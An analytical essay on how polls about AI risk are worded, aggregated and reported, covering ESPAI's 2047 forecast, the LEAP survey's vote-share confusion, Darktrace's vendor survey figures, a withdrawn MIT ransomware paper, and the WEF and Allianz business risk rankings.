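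A yes-or-no question can make similar opinions look quite different again. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36% agreed, and 64% disagreed, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of the 64% may have put the chance at 5% and decided that 5% didn't count as "plausible", so the result doesn't show that a majority dismissed the danger.

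### An open question

ESPAI asks respondents about extinction directly and has them estimate its probability. The University College London team that ran the larger survey, which had a response rate of about 4%, instead asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, which ranked sixteenth, below hype. The most common concern was malicious use at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%.

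The article's subtitle includes a question and the answer "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. A researcher might put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and be almost certain that faked videos will distort the next election in her country. If someone asked what worried her most, she would write about the videos. The London survey would count her under misinformation, while ESPAI would count her among the majority who give extinction at least a 5% chance. If every AI researcher were like her, the London team would correctly report that 0% named existential risk, and ESPAI would correctly report that 100% took it seriously.

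There is some evidence that many real researchers resemble her. In ESPAI's ratings of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information came top, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh by the share of people who chose "extreme concern". So researchers whose median estimate for the chance of extinction is 5% still put misinformation first when they can compare the two.

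People don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, which is why the imaginary researcher can seem irrational. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people works out at 400 million expected deaths, far more than any faked video is likely to cause. But people worry about things that are close, that they read about or that affect their own work, and they answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first.

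The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" had its own category, with 4.0%, as did "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). ESPAI's question would have combined at least some of these with extinction. These four categories and extinction add up to 12.0%, but that is an upper limit because the team could give an answer more than one label (the shares in the full table add up to about 137%). Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure is incomplete.

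The open question has the advantage of not suggesting answers to respondents, so its results are good evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. A closed list can't provide that evidence, particularly a short one such as the four options in a poll by the security news site Dark Reading, because respondents can choose only what the pollster has thought of. But an open question that allows only one main worry doesn't measure how likely researchers think the others are.

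### What a rating of concern measures

ESPAI's eleven ratings are easier to compare with one another because respondents used the same four-point scale for each, but the scale does not separate likelihood from severity.

Suppose one risk has a 90% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $900 billion. The expected damage is $900 million in each case, so a careful respondent might rate them as equally concerning, even though they call for different responses. A government could budget for the first and pay for the damage if it happens, but it would want to prevent the second, or at least make sure that the country could survive it.

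Some of ESPAI's results may hide a difference of this kind. 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents may well have considered the first unlikely but far more deadly and the second close to certain, but we can't tell from the ratings.

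The wording of the scenario also complicates the results, because a more extreme outcome is worse but less likely. About 47% of ESPAI's respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in a scenario where near-full automation leaves most people "economically powerless". In a Gallup poll of the public from the same year, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that the severity built into such questions explains part of the difference. The two polls also surveyed different groups, and one measured concern while the other measured expectations, so they are poor evidence on whether researchers worry less about jobs than the public does.

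The obvious remedy is to ask about likelihood and severity separately, as a Delphi study at MIT did with a five-level severity scale. This takes longer and may be harder for respondents, but it produces two numbers that a risk assessment can use.

### Turning answers into a date

Grace and colleagues calculated ESPAI's 2047 figure from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability for any year. They then averaged the probabilities across respondents for each year, and the average reached 50% in 2047.

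A survey summary can report the median instead of the mean, and the two can be far apart when opinion is sharply divided. Suppose five experts put the chance of an event happening by some date at 0%, 1%, 2%, 80% and 97%. The mean is 36% and the median is 2%. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the experts think the event has a fair chance of happening, while someone who saw only the median would conclude that they think it almost certainly won't.

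ESPAI's respondents were similarly divided about occupations. Adamczewski found that a large majority gave very low probabilities of full automation by 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. Most respondents considered full automation by 2500 almost certain, but a group of doubters lowered the mean.

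Adamczewski's own analysis used medians and counted tasks and occupations as two versions of one question, with equal weight. It can be compared with a rerun of the published method:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

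The rerun gives 2110 for occupations, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The year 2843 is a product of the method. If a fifth of respondents think an event will practically never happen, the mean probability can't reach 80% for centuries, however sure everyone else is. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those doubters are.

The right method is not obvious. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. Other methods failed altogether, including averaging the years directly, because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for when machines will have a 90% chance of doing every task is about 457,000 years, and four "never" answers among the 875 people in that group would be enough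 to produce it.

The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and a few fit very badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced all the curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the overall result hardly changed.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations (2116). The sample is small, but it suggests that people who learn about ESPAI second-hand mostly hear the earlier date.

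Adamczewski recommends publishing a range rather than a single year, such as 2048 to 2103, the years when the combined forecast reaches 20% and 80%. Even this range doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Part of this spread comes from the different wordings, so one could argue, as Adamczewski notes, that expert opinion on the subject is undefined or unstable, and that there is no settled belief for a better question to uncover. Combining the versions is still a sensible compromise for anyone who needs a number, but the truth need not lie between the answers they produced.

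### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made its mistake with the LEAP survey later, when it described the results. Murphy and colleagues first published a 23% chance of "rapid" progress and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, but both figures were predicted shares of the panel's votes.

The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easily confused:

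- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Panelists received the last of these wordings. The report described the second in a footnote, and its main text presented the results as if they were answers to the first.

To answer the question they received, panelists had to combine their own forecast with a guess about how well their colleagues would judge events:

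expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is not

Panelists with very different beliefs can reach the same figure, as these invented examples show:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

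The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP uses the squared error, so the best answer is the weighted average above. If it used the absolute error, the panelist in the first row should answer 20%, the share that would choose "rapid" in the outcome that panelist considers by far the most likely.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and it ended without a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The institute has corrected its report, but the correction can't establish which question each panelist had in mind. If most panelists made the same mistake that appeared in the report, the original sentence may describe their beliefs better than the corrected one.

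The institute had a good reason for asking indirectly. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also objected that the criticism had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. titotal accepts this, but replies that only a handful of the survey's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that this one came closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question about the panel's votes, which the institute could score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panelists in a later round gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress"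 scenario.

Another complaint was about the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw* argues that panelists had no option for stagnation, and that even the "slow" scenario described so much progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, that it may have pushed answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Because informed people disagreed about whether the lowest option had already happened, the 28% for "slow" is hard to interpret even as a share of votes.

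## What do polls of security professionals show, and does the sponsor matter?

The surveys of AI researchers discussed so far come mostly from universities and non-profit groups. Polls of security professionals usually come from companies that sell security software, which benefit when people hear that the threats they protect against are widely feared. Darktrace's 2026 survey helps show how much this matters, because the company published enough of the detailed answers for readers to check its headlines.

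### How Darktrace reached 92%

Darktrace asked respondents how concerned they were "about the security implications of the following AI technologies" in their organisation. It listed third-party tools such as ChatGPT, models built in-house, and AI agents. The published chart has four levels of concern: "extremely", "very", "moderately" and "not". The share of people who count as concerned depends on how many levels one adds together:

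| Levels included | AI agents | Third-party AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 15% | 14% |
| Extremely or very | 45% | 44% |
| Extremely, very or moderately | 77% | 76% |
| All of these, plus "not" | 93% | 90% |

(The chart doesn't name the technologies, but the first set of answers matches the 44% that Darktrace reports for third-party tools, and the third set is almost certainly the one for agents.)

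The top three levels add up to less than 92%. The total reaches 92% only if it includes the 16% at the level marked "not", and that sum is one point too high, presumably because of rounding. The four levels for agents add up to only 93%, so there was probably a fifth. The most likely explanation is that "not" is short for "not very concerned" and that the missing 7% or so chose "not at all". If so, the 92% includes everyone who felt even slight concern, and about one in six of them chose an answer that most people would take to mean they weren't worried.

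Darktrace has also used a narrower definition. A week after the survey came out, the company launched Darktrace / SECURE AI, a product that monitors AI agents and the prompts people give to AI tools. The announcement, which a British trade association reprinted as ADS's *Darktrace releases Darktrace / SECURE AI* (2026), put the share concerned about agents at 76%. Early coverage, such as OODA Loop's *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*, used the same figure. By March 26, the headline of a company blog post, Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), gave the figure as 92%, based on the same survey responses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, republished the post on its site.

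Switching definitions does the most harm when two figures appear side by side. Darktrace's launch post lists the 44% who are "extremely or very concerned" about third-party tools directly above the 92% who are "concerned" about agents. The share who are "extremely or very concerned" about agents is 45%, but most readers will conclude from the list that agents worry twice as many people as third-party tools do.

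The breakdown by industry has a similar problem. In its captions, the share "extremely or very concerned" about agents ranges from 66% to 87% across five sectors, but the figure for the whole sample is 45%. Unless respondents in other sectors were much less concerned, the captions' figures probably also count people who were only moderately concerned.

### The 87% and the 96%

Darktrace reports two different results of 87%. In one, respondents agreed that "AI is significantly increasing the sophistication and success rate of malware." In the other, they said AI was significantly increasing the number of threats their security operations team has to deal with. Darktrace doesn't show the answer scale for either, but a neighbouring question let respondents agree or disagree "strongly" or "somewhat", so the 87% probably combines strong and weak agreement.

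The malware statement also makes two claims at once. A respondent who sees cleverer malware every month but stops all of it would still have to agree or disagree with the whole sentence. Few respondents can know the success rate of malware, since they see only the attacks they detect on their own networks.

The 96% combines the 45% of respondents who strongly agreed and the 51% who somewhat agreed, according to Darktrace, that "AI-powered security solutions significantly improve our defensive capabilities." The heading above the chart refers instead to the "speed and efficiency" of security work, which is a different claim because a team can work faster without stopping more attacks.

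The total was also 96% in 2024 and 2025. But the share who strongly agreed rose from 44% to 50% and then fell to 45%, so enthusiasm dropped in the latest year even though the total stayed the same. Answers varied more by job. Among chief information security officers (CISOs), who run security departments and usually have a large say in what they buy, 56% strongly agreed, compared with 25% of threat analysts. CISOs may have a better view of the overall benefit, or they may be defending their purchases.

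An earlier edition gives a reason to trust the executives less. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) reports that 60% of executives claimed to know exactly which types of AI their security tools used, compared with 42% of all respondents. Darktrace suggested that the gap might reflect leaders' need to show confidence rather than greater technical skill. In the same survey, 63% of respondents believed that their tools used only or mostly generative AI, which Darktrace said was rarely true. Darktrace sells products built on other kinds of AI, which gives it a motive to say this. But if Darktrace is right, most of these respondents were mistaken about software their own organisations had bought, and it is hard to see why they would know more about the software their attackers use.

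### Who answered

The research firm AimPoint Group ran the 2026 survey online in October and November 2025. The 1,540 respondents came from 14 countries, and all worked in organisations with at least 500 employees. Darktrace does not explain on its methodology page how AimPoint found these people, how it checked that they worked in security, how many declined, or whether it weighted the answers. Without a response rate, readers cannot estimate how much non-response might have distorted the results, as they can for ESPAI, which reports one.

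The web page also contains errors. The shares for different job roles add up to 112%, which could be correct only if some people were counted twice. The industry chart puts 56% of respondents in energy, 51% in finance, 49% in government, 39% in healthcare and 34% in manufacturing. Darktrace reports the same numbers in the same order for respondents' top concerns about AI, so somebody seems to have pasted the wrong data into the chart. This looks like careless web editing and isn't evidence that AimPoint did its job badly, but readers of the page can't tell which industries the respondents came from.

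### From a readership poll to 500 CISOs

Darktrace at least published its questions and sample size, but another widely quoted figure is much less well documented. In early 2026 the security news site Dark Reading announced that agentic AI had come first in a poll about the year ahead, with 48%. According to the site's introduction to the results, reproduced in OODA Loop's *2026: The Year Agentic AI Becomes the Attack-Surface Poster Child* (2026), experts had sent its reporters their predictions for 2026 in December, and the site asked readers to choose among the four most common. The introduction doesn't give the number of voters.

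According to the news site Claw Times, the other three options concerned deepfakes, boards' recognition of cyber risk, and the adoption of passwordless login. Of the four, only agentic AI and deepfakes could be ways of attacking a company. Readers couldn't choose ransomware, stolen passwords or unpatched software, which have caused many breaches. If readers had picked at random, each option would have received about 25%, so 48% shows that agentic AI was on their minds, but not that they thought it more dangerous than ransomware.

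Other sites left out most of this when they repeated the number. *2026: The Year Agentic AI Becomes the Attack-Surface Poster Child*, a blog post with the same title by the security company SecureAuth, calls it an "industry poll". *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* (2026) quotes the 48% alongside two figures from a separate Cisco report. CallSphere's *Dark Reading: 2026 Is the Year AI Agents Become the Attack Surface* credits Cisco's two figures to Dark Reading as well, and mentions a survey of 500 CISOs. CallSphere appears to have merged the two sources, though that doesn't explain where the 500 CISOs came from.

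| Version | Who answered | What 48% chose |
|---|---|---|
| OODA Loop, reproducing Dark Reading | Dark Reading's readers | One of four predictions for 2026 |
| SecureAuth | Cybersecurity professionals | The primary target for attackers |
| *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents* | Cybersecurity professionals | The top attack vector |
| Claw Times | Cybersecurity professionals, in a readership poll | The single most dangerous attack vector |
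| CallSphere | CISOs | The top attack vector |

The right-hand column changes as much as the middle one. A target is something attackers go after, and a vector is their route in. A company worried about agents as targets would protect its own agents, while a company worried about agents as vectors might spend the money on keeping other people's agents out.

SecureAuth's post also shows how a poll can seem to confirm a prediction without any new observations of attacks. The poll's options were predictions that experts had sent in, and readers who follow those experts picked from that short list. SecureAuth, a company in the same business as the experts, then presented the result as confirming what many security leaders had been expecting. Its chief executive, Geoffrey Mattson, had contributed to Dark Reading's coverage of predictions for 2026. The readers may still have been right, and incident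 records for 2026 can be used to check.

### How a sponsor can shape a poll honestly

All of these results could have been produced without inventing data. A sponsor who makes all the ordinary decisions that go into a poll can change its result substantially.

A survey's choice of subject limits what respondents can report. Darktrace asked people how worried they were about AI technologies, but did not ask them to compare AI with unpatched servers or stolen passwords. A respondent who considers agents the tenth most serious problem on her network could only report that she was moderately concerned about them.

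Whoever writes a survey's answer options limits which obstacles respondents can blame. Darktrace asked respondents to rate eight obstacles to defending against AI-powered threats on a scale from 1 to 5. One was "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures," and Darktrace sells such countermeasures. It came second with an average of 3.23, but the eight averages ranged only from 2.95 to 3.26, so the order means little. A later Darktrace blog post cited this obstacle as an example of the things "money can't buy", which may be true of the knowledge but not of the countermeasures.

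The choice of respondents matters because people in different jobs answer differently. With the same statement and scale, a poll of CISOs alone would have found 56% strongly convinced of the benefits of AI-powered security, while a poll of threat analysts alone would have found 25%. A company that wants to reach people with budgets has a good commercial reason to poll them, and it may never notice how this affects the result.

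A survey's sponsor can choose which answers to release. Darktrace's 2025 announcement, as relayed in SecurityInfoWatch's *CISOs report increase in AI-powered cyber threats impacting their organizations* (2025), opens with the finding that 78% of CISOs reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats, though CISOs made up less than a third of the sample. A survey that covers 14 countries, several job roles and five sizes of company will nearly always include some group with an alarming answer. In 2026, for example, 77% of respondents in Japan said they were not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats, compared with 21% in Brazil. Japanese companies are unlikely to be that much worse defended. Darktrace attributes some of the variation to culture, which suggests that the question partly measures how willing people are to admit weakness.

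The sponsor's last decision is the headline, which is the only part that counts for most readers. In the heading of its April 28 post, Darktrace wrote that 87% see more AI-driven threats, "but few feel ready to stop them". In the survey, 46% agreed that they were not adequately prepared and 54% disagreed, so "few" refers to more than half of respondents.

### What drug trials can tell us

Measuring the overall effect of vendor sponsorship would require many pairs of polls on the same question, one with a vendor behind it and one without, and nobody seems to have done this for AI security. Medical researchers have done something similar. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely to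 report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported that a product worked, 63 or 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would.

The reviewers didn't find that company-funded studies were generally worse by the usual measures of quality, and these studies more often reported proper blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The difference probably comes from other choices, such as what a company compares its drug with, which outcomes it measures and which results it publishes. Polls involve closely similar choices, so this part of the finding very likely applies to them too.

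The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to polls. One can't divide Darktrace's 92% by 1.27 to remove the sponsor's influence, because the 27% describes how many more studies come out favourable, not how far each result is inflated. There are reasons to expect a larger effect in polls. Drug companies usually have to register trials in advance, and regulators review the data before a drug goes on sale, whereas a security company can write its questions, look at the answers and then decide what the survey was about. But a misleading poll is easy to correct if the sponsor publishes the full answers, as Darktrace did for its question about concern.

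### When one answer is worth $10 billion

An advantage of percentages is that each respondent counts only once. If one of Darktrace's 1,540 respondents lied, the result would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Surveys that ask how much money people have lost lack this protection. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that a handful of answers determines most published estimates of cybercrime losses.

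Such an estimate scales up the losses that respondents report:

estimated total = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of reported losses

In a survey of 1,000 people that is meant to represent 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 others. If one of them reports losing $50,000, that answer adds

200,000 × $50,000 = $10 billion

to the national total, whether the loss was real, misremembered or a typing error.

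Errors in reported losses don't cancel out. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so people can understate a loss only by the amount they lost, but they can overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the analysts excluded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

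A single answer could easily distort a survey's estimate of losses from AI-enabled attacks. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 companies, chosen to represent 200,000, what such attacks cost them last year. Twenty report a loss. Nineteen of these put it at $50,000, and one puts it at $20 million. Each company stands for 200, so the estimate is about $4.2 billion, and 95% of it comes from one answer. If that respondent typed an extra zero and the real loss was $2 million, the estimate should have been $590 million. A larger sample helps less than one might hope, because real losses are also very unequal, and a survey that misses the few largest victims will produce an estimate that is far too low.

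Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median as a quick check. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the average was $857 and the median $200, which implies that the top 1% of victims accounted for about 59% of the losses. They would discard any estimate that lacks a median or another measure of concentration.

Their argument about rare events does apply to percentages. When few people have experienced something, small differences in who replies have a large effect on the result. If 2% of companies have suffered a certain kind of attack, and victims are five times as likely as others to answer a survey about it, the result will be about 9%. Wrong answers can also inflate the figure. If every company replies, but 5% of those that were never attacked mistakenly say they were, the result will be 6.9%, and most of the companies counted as victims will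 never have been attacked. An error rate of 5% doesn't seem high, since few security managers can tell whether an attacker used AI.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that the cybercrime surveys they examined can't be trusted at all. That is fair for dollar totals but too harsh for questions about opinions, since respondents at least know what they think. Florêncio and Herley also criticize surveys that don't disclose their methods, and that criticism applies to both kinds of question.

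### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Counting recorded attacks instead of polling opinions doesn't solve the sponsorship problem if a vendor helps decide which attacks count as AI-driven. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to AI-enabled groups. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two at the security company Safe Security.

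The paper's list of groups shows how the researchers arrived at that number. It contains eight names, from LockBit with 815 attacks to Funksec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers had labelled each group as a user of AI and then counted every attack it carried out. Even if all eight labels were correct, the 80% would be the share of attacks by groups that had used AI for something, not the share of attacks that involved AI. With so few groups, a single wrong label could also change the result substantially. If LockBit alone didn't belong on the list, the figure would drop from 81% to 52%.

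There were good reasons to doubt the labels. According to specialists cited in Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, it was unclear how the researchers had established that AI was involved. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both date from 2017 and spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, pointed out that companies that respond to attacks kept finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

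MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after this criticism, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. By then the number had been circulating for months. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote on a security news site that AI "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic wasn't theoretical (*When Ransomware Meets AI*, 2025).

As with the Dark Reading poll, the claim grew stronger at each step. A group that may have used AI was described as AI-enabled, its attacks were then described as AI-driven, and finally four-fifths of all ransomware was attributed to AI. MIT's name probably made the claim more believable, since readers had less reason to be wary of a university working paper than of a Safe Security press release. The withdrawn paper's failure shows only that this evidence about 2023 and 2024 was bad, not that AI attacks are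 a myth. Attackers have used ARTEX, the AI-agent framework mentioned earlier, in real intrusions since August 2026.

### What these polls are good for

The best argument for polling security staff is that they see attacks that never become public. Companies often keep quiet about a breach if the law lets them, and the news covers only a small part of what happens on corporate networks. In the ARTEX case where an attacker collected keys across a customer's cloud systems, Darktrace did not name the customer, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the attack without Darktrace's account. An anonymous poll can reach thousands of people who know about such attacks, long before anyone compiles official statistics.

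The argument is strong for questions like "Did an attacker get into your systems through an AI agent in the past year?" and weak for "How concerned are you?", which people can answer without having seen anything. It also suggests that Darktrace's investigations are better evidence than its poll, because they show what the attackers did, in what order, and which parts the analysts couldn't determine. The investigations establish that such attacks happen but not how common they are, since they cover only Darktrace's customers and the company chooses which to publish.

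Results that don't suit the sponsor also deserve extra weight, because a company has less reason to produce or publicise them. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks by itself, yet it reports that only 14% of security professionals let AI do this without human involvement. It also reports that the share who felt inadequately prepared fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, a decline that would not help it frighten customers into buying.

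Asking the same questions every year is another strength, though the results can also cast doubt on a question. In 2026, 73% of respondents reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats, compared with 74% two years earlier. TechRound reported the earlier figure as the share who had "experienced" AI-powered threats. Darktrace describes a surge in AI-driven attacks over this period, so the share should have risen if the question tracked such attacks.

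A government survey gives another reason not to take the 73% literally. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, which samples businesses at random instead of relying on volunteers, found that 74% of those with at least 250 employees had noticed any cyber breach or attack in the previous year, including phishing emails and attacks that did no harm. The two surveys cover different countries and slightly different times, but it would be strange if about the same share of organisations had felt a significant impact from AI-powered threats as had noticed any attack at all. Darktrace's respondents were probably counting the effort of preparing for AI-powered threats as an impact. That is a reasonable way to read the question, but it makes their answers weak evidence of how many attacks there were.

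Professional bodies aren't a fully independent alternative, because many of them work with vendors. CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) has ISC2, the association that certifies security professionals, among its sponsors, alongside about ten companies that sell security products. A group that large can't easily steer a survey towards one member's product, but nearly all of them gain if security seems urgent. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), whose author works for a security company. Since excluding every survey with a vendor behind it would leave very few, it makes more sense to ask each sponsor for the full set of answers and an account of how it found its respondents. Darktrace supplied most of the answers to its survey but almost no information about how it recruited respondents.

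## Do executives and researchers act as if they believed their answers?

Darktrace asked only about AI and security, whereas the best-known surveys of business risk include AI in a long list of risks, from war to product recalls. A respondent can rank AI near the top without having to do anything about it. A high rank (stated concern) is therefore more convincing if companies also spend money, accept restrictions or turn down business because of AI (revealed concern). Researchers' answers can be compared with their actions in the same way, since many of them have some choice about what they study.

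### What the big risk surveys ask

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* used 1,302 survey responses from August and September 2025. Only some respondents were executives; others worked in universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. The organisers kept any response that took at least two minutes and contained at least one answer besides personal details. The severity section alone asked for 66 ratings (33 risks over two periods), more than anyone could think about in two minutes.

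AI has three very different ranks in the results:

| What respondents had to do | How the organisers combined the answers | AI's rank out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 | Counted the votes | 8th |
| Rate each risk's severity over two years, from 1 to 7 | Averaged the ratings | 30th |
| Rate each risk's severity over ten years, from 1 to 7 | Averaged the ratings | 5th |

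It seems odd to put AI eighth for this year and thirtieth for the next two. But only 4% of respondents, or about 52 people, picked AI as the likeliest crisis. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 3%. A small group can lift a risk up a list of votes, whereas an average also includes everyone who thinks the risk is minor. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict or misinformation. (Misinformation came second over two years, a ranking that a later section checks against incident records.)

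Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* described AI as "surging" from 30th to fifth. The same people gave both rankings in the same sitting, each for a different future period, so the gap between them doesn't show a rise in concern. On the ten-year list, AI had risen one place since the year before.

The World Economic Forum's other survey covers executives in particular. Between March and June 2025, its organisers asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about risks to their own countries. They published only the top five risks for each economy, so a risk could worry executives much more than before and still not appear.

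### How a rank can rise by itself

Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) is closer to a survey of business people. In October and November 2025, the insurer asked 3,338 people in 97 countries to name up to three risks they considered most important for an industry they knew well. Respondents included customers, brokers and Allianz's own underwriters and risk consultants. AI rose from tenth place to second.

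Allianz bases its arrows for rising and falling risks on rank and ignores the percentages, which can produce strange results:

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10th (10%) | 2nd (32%) |
| Natural catastrophes | 3rd (29%) | 5th (21%) |
| Climate change | 5th (19%) | 6th (19%) |
| Blackouts and infrastructure failures | 12th (9%) | 11th (8%) |
| Insolvency | 16th (6%) | 15th (5%) |

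The same share of people chose climate change in both years, but it fell a place because AI overtook it. Insolvency rose a place although fewer people chose it. A reader who saw only the changes in rank would think that businesses had become more worried about insolvency and less worried about the climate.

The percentages are better, but they also depend on what else is on the list. In both years the shares for all the risks add up to roughly 270%, or about 2.7 risks per respondent, so when AI gained 22 points, other risks had to lose them. Natural catastrophes lost eight points, pollution five and fire four. Allianz attributes the drop for natural catastrophes to factors such as a quiet hurricane season, though insured losses reached $100 billion for the sixth year running. A manager who fears floods as much as last year will stop naming them once three other risks seem bigger.

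A 22-point rise is too large to dismiss as a side effect of other risks falling, but Allianz also renamed the category. In 2025 it was "New technologies", with the impact of AI as an example, and in 2026 it became "Artificial intelligence", with examples that included implementation challenges, legal liability and misinformation. People who were already worried about AI in 2025 may not have looked for it under "New technologies". Allianz mentions the new name in its notes on method, but its commentary attributes the rise to the spread of AI and its risks. If Allianz had shown half the respondents the old name, it could have measured how much of the rise came from the change of name.

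The new category is also very broad. A manager who fears that an expensive AI project will fail counts the same as one who fears a lawsuit after a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A risk can also be serious without being a reason to avoid AI. When Allianz asked 1,084 respondents about AI's effect on their industry, 44% saw more benefits than risks and 19% saw more risks than benefits. Many of these companies would presumably keep buying AI even if every respondent had named it a top risk, and doing so would be consistent with their answers.

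A much more alarming poll came in June 2023, when Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld questioned 119 chief executives at an invitation-only summit (Fortune, 2023). Of these, 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that the other 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried. Those two groups make up the whole sample, so the results have no category for a chief executive who thought it might happen in thirty years. Sonnenfeld also asked only whether AI *could* do this, and someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance can honestly answer yes.

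In a separate question, 58% said that talk of an AI catastrophe was not overstated. Since 58% had also said that AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or answered quickly between sessions. 87% said that AI's opportunities were not overstated, so at least 29% must have said both this and that AI could destroy humanity within a decade. It would be hard to infer from these answers what the respondents did at work.

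### What companies do

Security spending is the obvious place to look for evidence that companies act on their concerns. Allianz asked 1,395 respondents how much their companies would need to invest in protection against cyber incidents, "including increasing AI-driven threats". Some 43% expected to need a high level of investment and 47% a moderate one. These answers are still opinions, because respondents did not have to show that anyone had approved the money. The question also covered every kind of cyber incident, most of which could happen without AI.

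Companies' actual spending is better evidence. In July 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on information security would rise from $213 billion in 2025 to $240 billion in 2026. Growing fear of AI could explain an increase of that size, but so could ordinary ransomware, stricter privacy laws or companies having more systems to protect. A ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost as much as £2.1 billion, according to an estimate that Allianz quotes, and a board that read about it could have raised its security budget without thinking about AI.

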